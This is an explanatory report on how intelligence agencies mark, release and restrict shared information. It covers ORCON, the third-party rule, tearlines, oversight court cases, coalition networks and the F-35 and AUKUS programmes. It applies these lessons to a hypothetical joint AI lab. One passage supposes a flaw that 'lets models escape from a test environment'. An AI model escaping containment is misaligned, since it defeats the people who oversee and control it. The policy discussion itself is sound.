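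ODNI's *Criteria and Conditions for Emergency Foreign Disclosure and Release* also lets the head of an agency share intelligence despite its markings when lives or the homeland are in imminent danger and the normal process would take too long. The danger must be likely to arise within 24 hours. The agency should share as little as possible, tell only those who need to act, and report to the originator within a day if it can and within thirty days at most. The document keeps its original markings, which still restrict any later sharing.

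### Tearlines

A tearline is a version of a report that gives the substance without the parts that would expose how an agency got it. The name comes from paper reports that had a line across the page, so the reader could tear off the part below it and pass it on. Today, a tearline is often a separate paragraph or document.

ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a September 2012 directive, tells agencies to write tearlines for the widest readership that security allows. Agencies may leave out details that identify a source, as well as information that a foreign government supplied under specific restrictions. The rest has to agree with the original, so if analysts thought an attack possible, agencies can't call it probable in the tearline.

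Agencies should attach a tearline to most reports that contain threat information. A recipient can also ask for one, naming the readers, stating the intended use and suggesting the text. The agency should generally answer a routine request within seven calendar days, and an urgent one, about an imminent threat to the United States or its people, within 24 hours. If the agency later revises its assessment of the source's reliability, it has to tell those who received the tearline.

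### A request from start to finish

Suppose an American agency files a report on a cargo ship, the *Marisol*. The markings in this example are simpler than those on a real report from a human source. The third paragraph can lack a release marking because this is a field report.

TOP SECRET//NOFORN

(TS//NF) A dock worker on our payroll watched the crew of the *Marisol* load six crates of missile guidance parts.

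(S//REL TO USA, AUS, CAN, GBR) The ship's owner has used a front company to deliver such parts to the same buyer twice since January.

(S) The *Marisol* will refuel in Auckland on 25 March.

An intelligence officer in the US Coast Guard reads the report on Monday 2 March and wants to give it to New Zealand, whose customs service could search the ship. No standing arrangement covers the subject. The report is marked NOFORN at the top because a report takes the strictest marking of any of its paragraphs, so she has to look at each paragraph separately.

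The originating agency must approve the first two, because the NOFORN paragraph is closed to all partners and New Zealand isn't on the other's list. The third dates from after June 2010 and carries no restriction, so she can treat it as RELIDO. The Coast Guard's own disclosure authority applies the test and approves it that afternoon, without consulting the originator. For the other two she sends a request:

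> This is a routine request. Please authorise release of paragraphs 1 and 2 to New Zealand so that its customs officers can search the *Marisol* in Auckland on 25 March. The release benefits the United States because the parts won't reach the buyer, and US officers have no power to search the ship there. New Zealand's intelligence service will store the report at Secret and will not pass it to another government or use it as evidence in court. We know of no other US agency with an interest.

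The agency has until Wednesday 11 March and replies a day early. It approves the second paragraph but refuses the first, explaining in writing that only a few people were on the quay and that a leak could get one of them killed.

She asks the same day for a tearline and suggests a sentence: "The *Marisol* is carrying six crates of missile guidance parts." The agency accepts it without the words "six crates of", since only somebody who had watched the loading could have counted them. She now has approved text for all three paragraphs, and the version for New Zealand looks like this:

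SECRET//REL TO USA, NZL

(S//REL) The *Marisol* is carrying missile guidance parts.

(S//REL TO USA, FVEY) The ship's owner has used a front company to deliver such parts to the same buyer twice since January.

(S//REL) The *Marisol* will refuel in Auckland on 25 March.

The report has dropped from Top Secret to Secret because it no longer mentions the dock worker. "REL" on its own means a paragraph has the same release list as the top line. The second paragraph is now open to all the Five Eyes, since New Zealand has been added to the three countries already on its list. The top line lists only New Zealand because nobody has cleared the other two paragraphs for Australia, Canada or Britain.

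A disclosure officer must put the new markings on the report before it leaves the US government and keep a version with the old ones. ODNI says this is to protect American relationships with other services. New Zealand's officials, for example, might be unhappy to learn that three partners had been on the list before them. According to the manual, an official may sometimes have to remove country names from the release list on the copy that goes abroad.

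The process took less than two weeks and ended while the ship was still at sea. If the officer had found the report the day before the *Marisol* docked, the fast routes might not have helped, because missile parts in a ship's hold don't obviously endanger anyone within 24 hours. She could have asked for a quicker answer, but the directive sets no deadline for one.

The customs officers in Auckland get a true report that is good enough to justify a search. They don't know that there are six crates, and the report doesn't show that a number was left out, so they may well stop looking if they find four.

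## What control does the originator keep after sharing?

Once New Zealand has its copy of the report on the *Marisol*, the United States can't take it back and has to rely on New Zealand's promise not to pass it to another government or use it in court. An originator's control after sharing consists of conditions like these and whatever makes the recipient keep them.

Most of the conditions come from two rules that people often confuse because their names overlap. American agencies mark particular items ORCON, short for "originator controlled", mainly to restrict what other American agencies do with them. The third-party rule is a promise between governments about the information one gives the other. British ministers call it the "control principle", and *Surveillance by intelligence services*, a survey of European oversight, also lists the name "originator control principle".

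| | ORCON | Third-party rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A US marking on a particular item | A promise between governments, written or informal |
| Who has to follow it | Whoever receives the item, mainly US agencies | The government that receives the information |
| What needs the originator's consent | Passing the item beyond its first distribution, or acting on it | Passing the information to a third party, or using it for a new purpose |
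| Who settles a dispute | The Director of National Intelligence | Nobody above the two governments |

### The promise in the 1961 agreement

Governments rarely publish the agreements that contain the third-party rule. The US State Department released one, the General Security Agreement between the United States and Britain, during the lawsuit that Privacy International and the Yale clinic brought. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, and Harold Caccia, the British ambassador, concluded it in an exchange of letters. It covers classified information in general, unlike the UKUSA agreement. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) quotes the General Security Agreement's main terms.

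In the American letter, a government that receives information gives four undertakings:

- It will not release the information to a third government without the approval of the government that supplied it.
- It will give the information substantially the same protection as the supplier does.
- It will use the information only for the purpose given.
- It will respect private rights in the information, such as patents, copyrights and trade secrets.

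Suppose Britain sends the United States a study of a foreign submarine's sonar so that the US Navy can plan its patrols. The Americans may not give the study to Norway without asking Britain, and they must store it about as securely as the British do. They may not use it to win an argument about arms exports. If it describes a sensor that a British company has patented, they may not give the design to an American competitor.

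An annex to the agreement has a shorter version of this rule, which Privacy International considers stricter. Under the annex, the recipient may not "disclose" the information to a third government without "prior consent", while the letter allows release with "approval". If the drafters used "disclose" as American officials do today, the recipient may not even discuss the information with a third government without that consent.

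The promise predates the agreement of 14 April 1961. A policy paper from around 1950, in records published by the US State Department, commits Britain to seeking American consent before it releases American or joint information to third nations. The 1961 agreement has also lasted. Privacy International found references to amendments in 1983 and 1984, and a US Government note on export controls still cites the agreement "as amended".

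Under another annex, which covers companies, classified material normally has to travel through government channels, and a firm controlled by a third country can't bid for classified contracts unless the releasing government makes an exception. A similar clause would be awkward for the European Future AI Initiative because AMD, one of its founding partners, is American.

The 1961 undertakings mention only a third government, not the recipient's own judges, members of parliament or inspectors. The hardest disputes about the rule have concerned those people.

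### ORCON's first weeks

ORCON took effect on 5 October 1975 under a directive from the Director of Central Intelligence, who then led the American intelligence agencies. According to correspondence in the CIA's *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking* (1975), an agency was to use the marking when a source was so sensitive that the agency needed "continuing knowledge and supervision" of how far the information travelled. Recipients needed the originator's permission to send a marked document beyond their "Headquarters elements" or to copy information from it into their own reports.

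Within four weeks, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to military commanders, asked for permission to send reports based mainly on ORCON material to the defence secretary, the service chiefs and the regional commanders without getting the originator's approval each time. It also asked whether that permission would still hold if the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was in Europe. The DIA's cable of 30 October is among the papers in the United States Intelligence Board's *DCID 1/7, ORCON Control Marking* (1975).

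The agencies disagreed about what "Headquarters elements" meant, which helps explain the cable. According to a CIA memo, the drafters meant a place, so any analyst who worked at a headquarters and needed the material for their duties could read it. Some users apparently thought it meant commanding officers.

On 7 November the DIA reported that a warning about Syria had reached the US commander in Europe 12 hours late, because staff first disagreed about the meaning of ORCON and then had to remove the restricted parts. The DIA asked the CIA to let its operations centre approve such releases on request. The CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs human sources, refused to give blanket permission for commanders, noting that its own clearance procedure already worked around the clock. But it agreed to let the DIA send its analysis of a CIA cable to any commander who had received the cable,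 provided the analysis carried the same restrictions.

Agencies were also using the marking far more than expected. The current wide use "was not anticipated," according to a memorandum drafted for Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, the director's deputy for the intelligence agencies. The memorandum included a request that every agency review its use of the marking. A staff officer thought the DIA's real complaint was with middle managers who overused ORCON.

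The CIA had a reasonable defence. The Defense Intelligence Notice, a DIA publication, went out in up to 200 printed copies and to some 200 cable addresses. An originator who allowed a sensitive report to be used in it had no other way to stop readers from extracting the information and passing it on. For some items, the clearance office had compromised by allowing the printed version but limiting the cable to 44 American addresses and one overseas commander named by the DIA.

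The CIA also reported that ORCON had not seriously delayed the main intelligence publications, whose editors knew how to ask for permission. This is consistent with the DIA's complaint, because an editor can wait until the afternoon for an answer much more easily than a duty officer with a warning to send.

The correspondence also explains why some documents carried both ORCON and NOFORN. ORCON restricts which organisations may have an item, so it would not have stopped a foreigner working inside an approved organisation from seeing a report. At the time, a British naval officer was running a branch of the US Navy's intelligence support centre.

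### How the present rules work

ODNI later replaced the rules with guidance that addresses several of the problems of 1975. Agencies must decide case by case whether to apply ORCON, and they may not use it on unclassified information or where another marking would give enough protection.

The information must also meet at least one of six criteria. It may:

- reveal a source or method that an adversary could then defeat
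- assess a weakness in counterintelligence
- assess a weakness in cybersecurity
- serve as the basis for investigative, operational or legal action
- be likely, if it leaked, to prompt a foreign government or group to start counterintelligence work
- fall under an agreement with another agency or government that requires ORCON

The originator should also separate the substance of a finding from the details of sources and methods, for example with a tearline, so most readers don't need the restricted part.

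Suppose a CIA informant in a bank reports that the bank moves money for an arms dealer, and the CIA sends an ORCON report on this to the Treasury's intelligence office. Anyone in that office with the right clearance and a need to know may read it, because the guidance treats each intelligence agency or office as a single organisation. The office may also share the report with officials who directly support the Treasury secretary, but it may not forward it to the State Department unless the CIA has put State on the distribution list or approved the transfer.

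The Treasury also needs the CIA's permission before it can freeze the dealer's account based on the report. Under the guidance, recipients may not take any investigative, operational or legal action based on ORCON information unless the originator has agreed in advance. The reason in this case is that a freeze might let the dealer work out who had talked.

This rule does not currently apply to joint AI labs, and its ban on acting without the originator's permission could be dangerous in one. Suppose a British team finds a flaw that lets models escape from a test environment and restricts its report under a rule copied from ORCON. A French team whose system has the same flaw might need British permission before taking that system offline. The lab would have to exempt protective measures from the ban, even if an observant outsider could infer the flaw from them.

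#### Permission in advance

An originator can avoid many requests by pre-approving further recipients or uses. It adds them to the distribution list or states them at the start of the text, in a form that both people and computers can read. In the bank case, the CIA could approve the State Department's sanctions staff when it first sends the report.

Agencies can also share ORCON material in online workspaces for a particular region or topic. The DNI's principal deputy designates these workspaces after consulting the agencies, and the consultation counts as pre-approval. Participants may post relevant reports there, but they may not share them outside the workspace with anyone who isn't already an authorised recipient.

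#### Requests, deadlines and appeals

For anything else, the recipient has to ask the originator. The request must include the reason the proposed reader needs the information and list every intended recipient and use. The originator must review it within three days, then either decide or justify taking longer. The extra time should generally not exceed seven days, though the requester can allow more.

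If someone must act on the information immediately, for instance to make an arrest or launch a military operation, the originator must answer the request as soon as possible and within 24 hours. If an imminent threat to life or the homeland requires an answer in less than eight hours, the requester uses the emergency procedure instead. These deadlines would not necessarily have helped with the Syria warning of 1975, because a 12-hour delay is within the 24-hour limit and would have broken no rule unless the warning counted as an emergency.

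An originator that refuses a request, even in part, must explain why in writing. The requesting agency can appeal to the DNI, and it can separately challenge the use of ORCON on the item. Recipients must record each further transfer and report figures to the originator and the DNI each year, which can show the originator how far its information has spread.

The 1961 undertakings between governments require the originator's consent before a partner passes something on, but they set no deadline for giving it, require no reasons for a refusal and offer no appeal. The partner can ask again or argue its case informally, but after that it has to accept the answer.

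### Why recipients comply

Governments go to considerable lengths to keep their promise under the third-party rule, even though no court enforces it and nobody can recall the shared copy. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of 13 October 2016* (2016) explains that intelligence services follow the rule because they share an interest in confidentiality and in being reliable, not because it is legally binding.

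Part of that interest is reciprocity, since every government in such an exchange is also an originator and wants others to treat its secrets as it treats theirs. In 2010, during a dispute about American intelligence in an English court, David Miliband, then Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament that the intelligence could just as easily have been British and the court foreign.

The partners' dependence on each other adds to the originator's control. In the House of Commons, the justice secretary, Kenneth Clarke, described Britain and its allies as "mutually very dependent" (Hansard, *Justice and Security Green Paper Debate*, 2011). The German court likewise accepted that the German and American services needed each other, citing the report of an earlier parliamentary inquiry into the foreign intelligence service, which had called the partnership with the United States "indispensable".

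If a recipient breaches the originator's confidentiality, the originator can stop sharing with it. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee (2021), a group of parliamentarians who oversee the agencies, says that if the country doesn't respect the confidentiality of the intelligence it receives, "we won't get given any". In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, one government similarly told the European Court of Human Rights that without an assurance under the third-party rule, states might refuse to transfer information at all.

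This sanction works only if the recipient still wants more material and the originator finds out about the breach. An originator can easily notice a disclosure in a judgment on a court's website, but may never learn of a minister's remark to a friendly ambassador. The breaches that governments cite therefore probably give a skewed picture of how well they keep the rule.

The political scientist James Igoe Walsh stresses hierarchy in *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing* (2010). A powerful state that fears betrayal can insist on directing or supervising part of a weaker partner's intelligence work, and the weaker partner may accept because it gets something it couldn't produce alone. The joint centre in Melbourne, where GCHQ controlled the technical work, had some features of this arrangement. Supervision partly solves the problem of hidden breaches because the stronger state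 can watch its partner from the inside.

Hierarchy helps much less when a strong partner misuses a weak originator's information. Privacy International mentions the case of Maher Arar, a Canadian whose own government had produced inaccurate intelligence about him. The information reached the United States, which detained him for 12 days and then sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian public inquiry reported in 2006 that the police had handed over much of their material without the usual written conditions on its use. Those conditions would have given Canada a clear ground for objecting before the Americans acted, though Washington might have ignored them and they would not have corrected the errors.

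### When a court is a third party

The Arar case also shows why somebody outside the agencies needs to see what they exchange. An error in a shared file can harm a person who doesn't know the file exists, and the agency that made the error may not want to look for it. But many governments interpret the third-party rule as covering their own overseers, so an inspector or a judge needs a foreign agency's consent to read a document that their own government holds. Privacy International argues that this can cripple independent oversight, because foreign agencies are unlikely to agree. The rule is a concrete reason to doubt that legislatures and courts can constrain the agencies effectively, as the legal scholar Deeks (2016) notes many people did after the disclosures about Western intelligence activities.

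#### Binyam Mohamed

In the best-known British case, Binyam Mohamed sued the British government in 2008 for documents that might help him before an American military commission. Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, had been in American detention in Pakistan in April 2002 and had arrived at Guantánamo Bay in 2004. His lawyers got access to the documents. The remaining dispute was whether the High Court could publish the seven short paragraphs of its judgment that summarised American intelligence in British files.

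The paragraphs appear in the Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Binyam Mohamed case* (2010). According to the summary, American interrogators had deprived Mohamed of sleep, shackled him during interviews and played on his fear of "disappearing". The judges wrote that one could readily call this at least cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. They also found that the reports had made this treatment clear to British intelligence officers.

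Miliband said he opposed publication because an English court would be releasing American intelligence against American wishes, not because of what the paragraphs contained. The High Court decided to publish anyway, and all three appeal judges upheld that decision, according to the Court of Appeal's *Summary of the judgments given on 10 February 2010* (2010).

The government lost the case but claimed that the court had upheld the control principle. Miliband told Parliament that the appeal judges had ordered publication only because an American court had made findings about the same treatment public in December 2009, and that they would otherwise have ruled for the government. He quoted their description of the principle as "integral to intelligence sharing", a rule that Britain and the United States applied rigidly. On this reading, the judges accepted that the rule protects intelligence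 even from an English court, but the American findings had already disclosed most of what it would have protected in this case.

The US DNI's office responded the same day that it deeply regretted the decision, which created "additional challenges", but that the two countries would remain united against violent extremists.

#### Did the ruling do any damage?

The UK Government later said that the Mohamed judgment had damaged intelligence sharing with the United States and therefore British security. It said in another paper that some allies had already acted to regulate or restrict their exchanges. Hansard records that George Howarth, an opposition MP, told the Commons that certain rulings had had a "material effect" on where allies would cooperate.

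None of these statements identifies a report that failed to arrive, and the government had an obvious interest in the conclusion because it was asking Parliament to change the law. The Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law (2012), a legal research institute, pointed out that the government did not expect court disclosures to stop partners from sharing information that would directly save lives. The centre also feared that the new law would let officials hide evidence of serious wrongdoing in which Britain might be involved, just to keep receiving intelligence. An ally could well have become more cautious about sharing background reporting while still sending urgent warnings, and the public evidence supports this better than it supports a complete end to sharing.

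Parliament sided with the government. Mohamed had used a procedure that lets a court order someone mixed up in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose information about it. Section 17 of the UK Parliament's *Justice and Security Act 2013* stops courts from using this power for sensitive information. According to the UK Government's explanatory notes, that roughly means anything that relates to, comes from or is held by the intelligence services, and anything whose disclosure a minister certifies would harm national security or international relations. An ally's objections over seven paragraphs therefore contributed to a lasting limit on what English judges may order.

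#### The NSA's search terms in Germany

The German case raised the same problem, but with a parliament instead of a court. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, searched data from an internet hub using search criteria, called "selectors", that the NSA supplied. In 2013 the press reported that the joint work had affected Germans and European Union offices. In March 2014 the German parliament, the Bundestag, set up a committee of inquiry, which asked for the selector lists. The German government asked the US government for consent, didn't get it, and refused to hand over the lists.

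Two opposition parties took the government to court and lost. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed that the committee had a right, in principle, to see the lists, and that a treaty could not by itself override this right because treaties rank below the constitution. But it held that the government's duty to keep its intelligence services working and able to cooperate with others outweighed the right.

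The court's most important finding on the third-party rule was that the originator decides who counts as a third party. The United States had expressly said that the parliamentary committee was one, and this was decisive, even though the applicants could argue that the committee was not an outsider because both countries knew their services were subject to parliamentary oversight. The United States also maintained that giving the committee the lists fell outside the purpose for which it had supplied them. A limit on use can therefore keep information from an overseer even where a limit on transfer might not.

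The court did put a duty on the recipient. The rule bans sharing without consent, so a government relying on it must make all reasonable efforts to get that consent. The German government had asked, and had also offered a substitute in the form of an independent expert, who studied the lists and reported to the committee. Even the public version of his report described the types of selector, gave figures for those the BND had rejected, and listed categories of target, such as German embassies and members of European governments. It did not name individual targets. The judges thought the names were of political interest but not essential to the committee's work.

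That judgement is open to question, because a committee that wants to know whether an ally spied on a particular minister can hardly find out from a category. The court also checked only whether the government's prediction of Washington's reaction was plausible. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *In the particular case of NSA selector lists* (2016), even a temporary loss of intelligence would have opened an intolerable gap in security. A partner that threatens to stop sharing intelligence can thus strengthen the recipient's legal case for secrecy, whether or not it would carry out the threat.

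### Making room for overseers

Four years later, another panel of the same court took a different approach in a case about the BND's foreign surveillance. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) held that the third-party rule must not obstruct legal oversight. It described the rule as a flexible administrative practice that the government could help shape. Germany still had to honour its existing assurances, but from then on it had to change its agreements with foreign services and design its oversight bodies so that partners would no longer regard those bodies as third parties.

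The judges wanted the overseers to have access to all BND documents, but required them to be independent, work under strict secrecy and stay outside parliament and its channels of communication. The court cited Britain as evidence that partners will tolerate this arrangement, because a special tribunal and a commissioner there can see everything they need to check the agencies. Miliband had told Parliament in 2010 that the British commissioners had a legal right to any document they required.

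This solution changes little for the Bundestag itself. The law may limit what the oversight bodies tell its members, who receive only regular briefings that preserve secrecy. The overseers can share their criticism with parliament, and so with the public, only in abstract terms. A body of this kind could have read the NSA's selectors and judged whether the BND had broken the law, but the committee that asked for the selectors still would not have seen them.

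Privacy International proposes the simpler remedy of adding a clause to each sharing agreement that explicitly allows both countries' oversight bodies to review what the agencies exchange. The rule has no fixed wording, since the 1961 agreement already contains two different versions of it. ORCON is a partial precedent inside the United States. Under the guidance, agencies should maintain and, where practicable, expand their practices for pre-approving ORCON material for the congressional oversight committees. Urgent requests on behalf of those committees get the 24-hour deadline.

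A charter also links the inspectors and commissioners of all five countries through the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council. The charter's parties are oversight bodies, and only the agency that produced a document can consent to sharing it, so the council presumably can't grant the exemption on its own.

A joint AI lab's founding agreement could include a clause listing the safety regulators, auditors and courts that may see restricted findings, and under what conditions, although no existing proposal does so. The members would agree on that list much more easily before the lab had produced anything embarrassing. The Bundestag's committee learned only after it had asked for the files that the US government considered it an outsider.

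## How well have graded markings worked in coalitions and joint weapons programmes?

Graded markings can fail to prevent leaks, and officials can use them to withhold information from a partner who needs it. Leaks are much easier to study than over-restriction because a leak often leads to an investigation and a trial, whereas an ally who never receives a report may not know that it exists. Most of the public evidence on over-restriction therefore consists of complaints from senior officials, few of which include figures.

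### NOFORN as a habit

Some of the complaints come from the people who lead the staff applying the markings. FedScoop (2019) reported that in August 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told attendees at a conference in Florida to take the word "NOFORN" out of their lexicon. His agency was developing a new intelligence database with allies at the time. SpaceNews quotes another American general, Schiess, who accepted that the label is sometimes necessary but thought it had become "too universal". Frank Kendall, then air force secretary, sent his department guidance asking managers to be more selective.

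An official training leaflet, *NOFORN pamphlet 11.1*, already tells staff to use the NOFORN marking "as sparingly as possible". The DoD CUI Program's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)*, a Pentagon advice sheet on sensitive but unclassified papers, asks them to consider REL TO first. The advice probably had little effect, because an officer who releases a paragraph by mistake may face an investigation, while hardly anyone gets into trouble for marking a harmless paragraph NOFORN.

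None of these sources counts how many NOFORN markings were unnecessary. The closest evidence concerns two other markings, which limit unclassified papers to federal employees, or to federal employees and contractors. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *DoD Policy and Training on Dissemination Controls for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (January 2026) reported on more than 100 documents collected during four earlier evaluations, all connected with military aid to Ukraine. Inspectors found 40 types of document from a single originator, of which only 12 had the required information block on the first page. All 12 carried some restriction on distribution, and eight carried one of the two markings described above.

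That is a small sample from one operation, so it can't show how common the problem is across the Pentagon. The inspectors explained that the department's training did not make clear whether staff could leave the restriction line blank, and that its website counted a blank line as a marking error. A conscientious employee could avoid the error by restricting the document. The Pentagon agreed to rewrite its instructions so that staff restrict papers "by exception, not default".

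The inspectors also compared their own checks with reviews by the department's organisations. The organisations reviewed over 48,000 documents from 2023 and reported that 9 per cent lacked the required block. The inspectors audited 300 documents published that year and found that 48 per cent lacked it. Neither sample establishes the true rate, but the gap is a good reason to have someone outside the originating team check its markings.

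Marking documents NOFORN by default is hardest to defend when the excluded foreigner works inside the American agency. *Beyond NOFORN* (Corbett and Danoy, 2022) proposes removing the restriction entirely for Five Eyes representatives in US intelligence agencies. This would let a British officer read the papers that colleagues at the next desk are discussing, and would remove the kind of barrier the NSA insisted on when it refused GCHQ a post in the 1980s. A narrower exemption covering only the subjects the officer works on would meet most of the practical need.

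### One network for 48 countries

In Afghanistan the United States and its allies tried a different solution by putting everyone on a network whose contents they could all read. RAND, an American research institute, studied the result for the US Army in *Lessons Learned from the Afghan Mission Network* (2014). The NATO-led force, ISAF, grew from about 5,000 troops in and around Kabul to well over 100,000 troops from 48 countries by 2010.

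Until then, these forces had used four main networks. The Americans had SIPRNet, their own secret network, and ran CENTRIXS-GCTF for partners in their wider campaign against terrorism. NATO had one secret network for the alliance and another for ISAF. RAND gives three reasons why nobody had joined them up: countries were used to keeping their data apart, security worries outweighed operational needs, and the systems were technically hard to connect.

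Some information could cross between networks through "guards", filters that check whether the content is allowed through. Guards can handle an aircraft's position sent in a fixed format, but they work badly on PDFs and Word documents because they can't reliably identify which sentences are sensitive. Officers put much of the useful context in these documents. Participants at a 2008 conference in Qatar concluded that running such material through guards "will break your sharing" and wouldn't reduce the risk effectively.

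They proposed removing the boundary instead, by having the United States turn its coalition system in Afghanistan into an ISAF network at a single classification level, connect it to NATO's, and move American users onto it for the Afghan mission. The builders started from a separate copy of CENTRIXS-GCTF and removed countries outside the operation, such as Russia. General David McKiernan, the ISAF commander, approved the plan in early 2009. His successor, General Stanley McChrystal, required every partner nation to share its data on the new network, which began operating in 2010. By 2011 all 48 countries were using it.

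With the Afghan Mission Network, an American officer decided whether allies could have a report by choosing which network to write it on. Officers writing on SIPRNet had to work out for each report whether allies could have it and then get it to them. Each country on the Afghan network kept its own system, such as Britain's Overtask or Italy's Caesar, and connected it to a common core under agreed technical rules.

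ISAF also organised the data by eight kinds of task, called mission threads, which included medical evacuation, artillery and air strikes, and countering roadside bombs. RAND considers this a good intermediate step between "need to know" and "need to share", because people receive data according to their mission, whatever their nationality or branch of service. The NSA had followed the same principle in its dealings with the joint centre in Melbourne.

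Route Fifty's *Battlefield network connects allied forces in Afghanistan* (2010) describes the Afghan network as the first for which the United States and its NATO allies there had set aside their own secret systems. Commanders had to give up a strong convention to do this. In the article, a US brigadier general says the norm had been that only American commanders command American formations and that "the U.S. military fights on SIPRNet".

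RAND credits the network with giving ISAF's members a better shared picture of the battlefield. But RAND gives no before-and-after figures, such as how long a warning took to reach a patrol, and it relied partly on interviews with the organisations that built the system. Brigadier Andy Bristow, chief of staff of the British contingent, called the network "the basic prerequisite for combat operations" and found it strange that anyone thought it extraordinary, according to Federal News Network's *DoD learns important lesson in developing coalition network*. The evidence supports the view that the network helped a great deal, but it is not enough to estimate how many lives or days the network saved.

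The allies had to accept more exposure of their information to get this improvement. RAND describes a direct trade-off between collaboration and information security, and ISAF's members had to relax rules that had slowed transfers. Far more people could access a report on the common network than one on SIPRNet. The most sensitive intelligence presumably stayed on national systems, so the network reduced the number of release decisions but did not eliminate them.

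The common network also came late, seven years after NATO took command of ISAF in 2003. RAND recommends setting one up before a crisis begins, in every region where the United States expects to work with allies. It adds that the partners' trust came largely from long-standing working relationships, which a new group of countries would not have at the start.

### Two leaks by people with the right passport

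The markings sort people mainly by nationality. Under the Pentagon's advice sheet, even a long-term permanent resident of the United States may not see NOFORN information, while an American with a second citizenship may if she works for the US government. Two of the best-known leaks of the past twenty years came from people who passed the nationality test.

In 2007 Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa and offered to sell secrets. He sold them until Canadian police arrested him in January 2012. For part of that time he worked at an intelligence centre in Halifax, where he could use Stone Ghost, a network that the Five Eyes countries share. He copied material from a secure computer and carried it out on a memory stick, and the Russians paid him about $3,000 a month. He pleaded guilty in October 2012, and a Nova Scotia court sentenced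 him to 20 years in prison in February 2013.

Every release decision in the Delisle case may have been correct. Canada was entitled to the material, and Delisle was a cleared Canadian who used it at work. The other four countries relied on Canada to vet and supervise him because they could not practically do so themselves. When an originator adds a country to a release list, it accepts the risk from the weakest part of that country's internal security.

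Jack Teixeira's case shows that excluding every ally doesn't prevent leaks. Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, helped maintain computer networks and had a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified text and photographs of documents, some marked NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals), to a Discord chat group. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November. The air force's inspector general found that people in his unit had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need and had failed to report it properly.

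Teixeira could get at the NOFORN reports because he was an American with a clearance and a job that gave him access to the system, even though he had no need to know what they contained. A British general could not lawfully have read them. The safeguard meant to keep an individual from material outside his duties failed, and a list of permitted countries can't replace it.

Nationality is still useful. These two cases can't show whether foreigners or citizens leak more often, and each additional country adds people who could leak. Nationality also indicates which government can investigate and punish someone. Canada could imprison Delisle, whereas the United States would have had to ask Canada to extradite him.

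NOFORN is also meant to keep information from friendly governments with different interests. Some of the reports Teixeira leaked described private discussions among allies, including South Korean officials. A trustworthy South Korean diplomat may still be the wrong person to read an American report about her own government. Nationality is a poor test of whether someone will keep a secret, but it is a sensible test for that kind of conflict of interest.

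A joint AI lab would face a severe form of the Teixeira problem. The engineers who maintain its computing cluster might be able to copy the model weights even if they aren't on a team that needs them. Giving the job only to citizens of the host country would not remove that risk.

### What F-35 partners got for their money

Intelligence partners mostly exchange reports, while partners in a weapons programme build something together and then have to use and repair it for decades. Belfield's example of graded access is the F-35 fighter, which eight countries helped the United States develop as partners at three levels. Britain, the only Level I partner, contributed about $2 billion. Italy and the Netherlands joined at Level II, Italy contributing roughly $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million. Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey joined at Level III and contributed between about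 $110 million and $175 million each.

A higher level gave a country more staff in the programme office and more influence over the design, but American officials still had to approve each transfer of technology under the rules on exports and military secrets. In July 2003 the US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) warned in *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* that the plan to give partners nearly the same aircraft would stretch American disclosure policy, and that late export approvals could delay the programme and prevent partner companies from bidding for work.

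Britain's position at the top settled little about its access to technology, and it quarrelled with Washington over this. The British wanted "operational sovereignty", the ability to operate, maintain and upgrade their aircraft without asking for American help each time. That ability depended heavily on access to software. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee that Britain could not buy the aircraft without the necessary technology. The two governments signed an agreement that December, and Drayson said he had received the assurances he needed.

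Those assurances did not include the source code, the human-readable version of the software. In November 2009 an American official in the programme told Reuters that no partner would receive it. The United States would instead set up a facility to reprogramme the software and distribute upgrades. Britain could therefore have the aircraft adapted to its needs but would depend on software it couldn't fully inspect or alter.

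This compromise is reasonable for a government that mainly wants a working aircraft, but less satisfactory for one that wants to know whether the system contains a fault or whether its partner could stop supporting it. Members of an AI lab would face the same choice between using a model through an API and holding its weights. The F-35 programme suggests that they should settle this in the founding agreement, since even the largest foreign contributor had to threaten to leave, five years after joining, to get a clear answer.

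### AUKUS and the end of most export licences

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in 2021. Under Pillar I, Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and under Pillar II the three countries work together on other advanced military technology. *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)* (Nicastro, 2024), a report for the US Congress, lists at least eight Pillar II working groups, including one on artificial intelligence. That makes Pillar II the closest thing to a joint AI programme among Five Eyes countries, although Canada and New Zealand are not members.

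The partners soon ran into NOFORN. The Washington Examiner's *US officials ‘strangling’ strategic partnership, Australia warns* reports that Tanya Monro, Australia's chief defence scientist, complained during Joe Biden's presidency that American officials were still using it to shut out their allies. She called the problem "a cultural matter" and said that senior leaders' good intentions were not enough unless the systems below them changed.

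Congress took up the same complaint in a statute, available on govinfo, that calls for a plan that includes reducing the use of NOFORN and creating a handling marking specific to AUKUS. A senior Pentagon civilian must update the defence committees twice a year through 2029. American staff could already write "REL TO USA, AUS, GBR" on a document, so a dedicated marking would add something only if it made sharing with both partners the default in AUKUS work and required officials to justify leaving one out.

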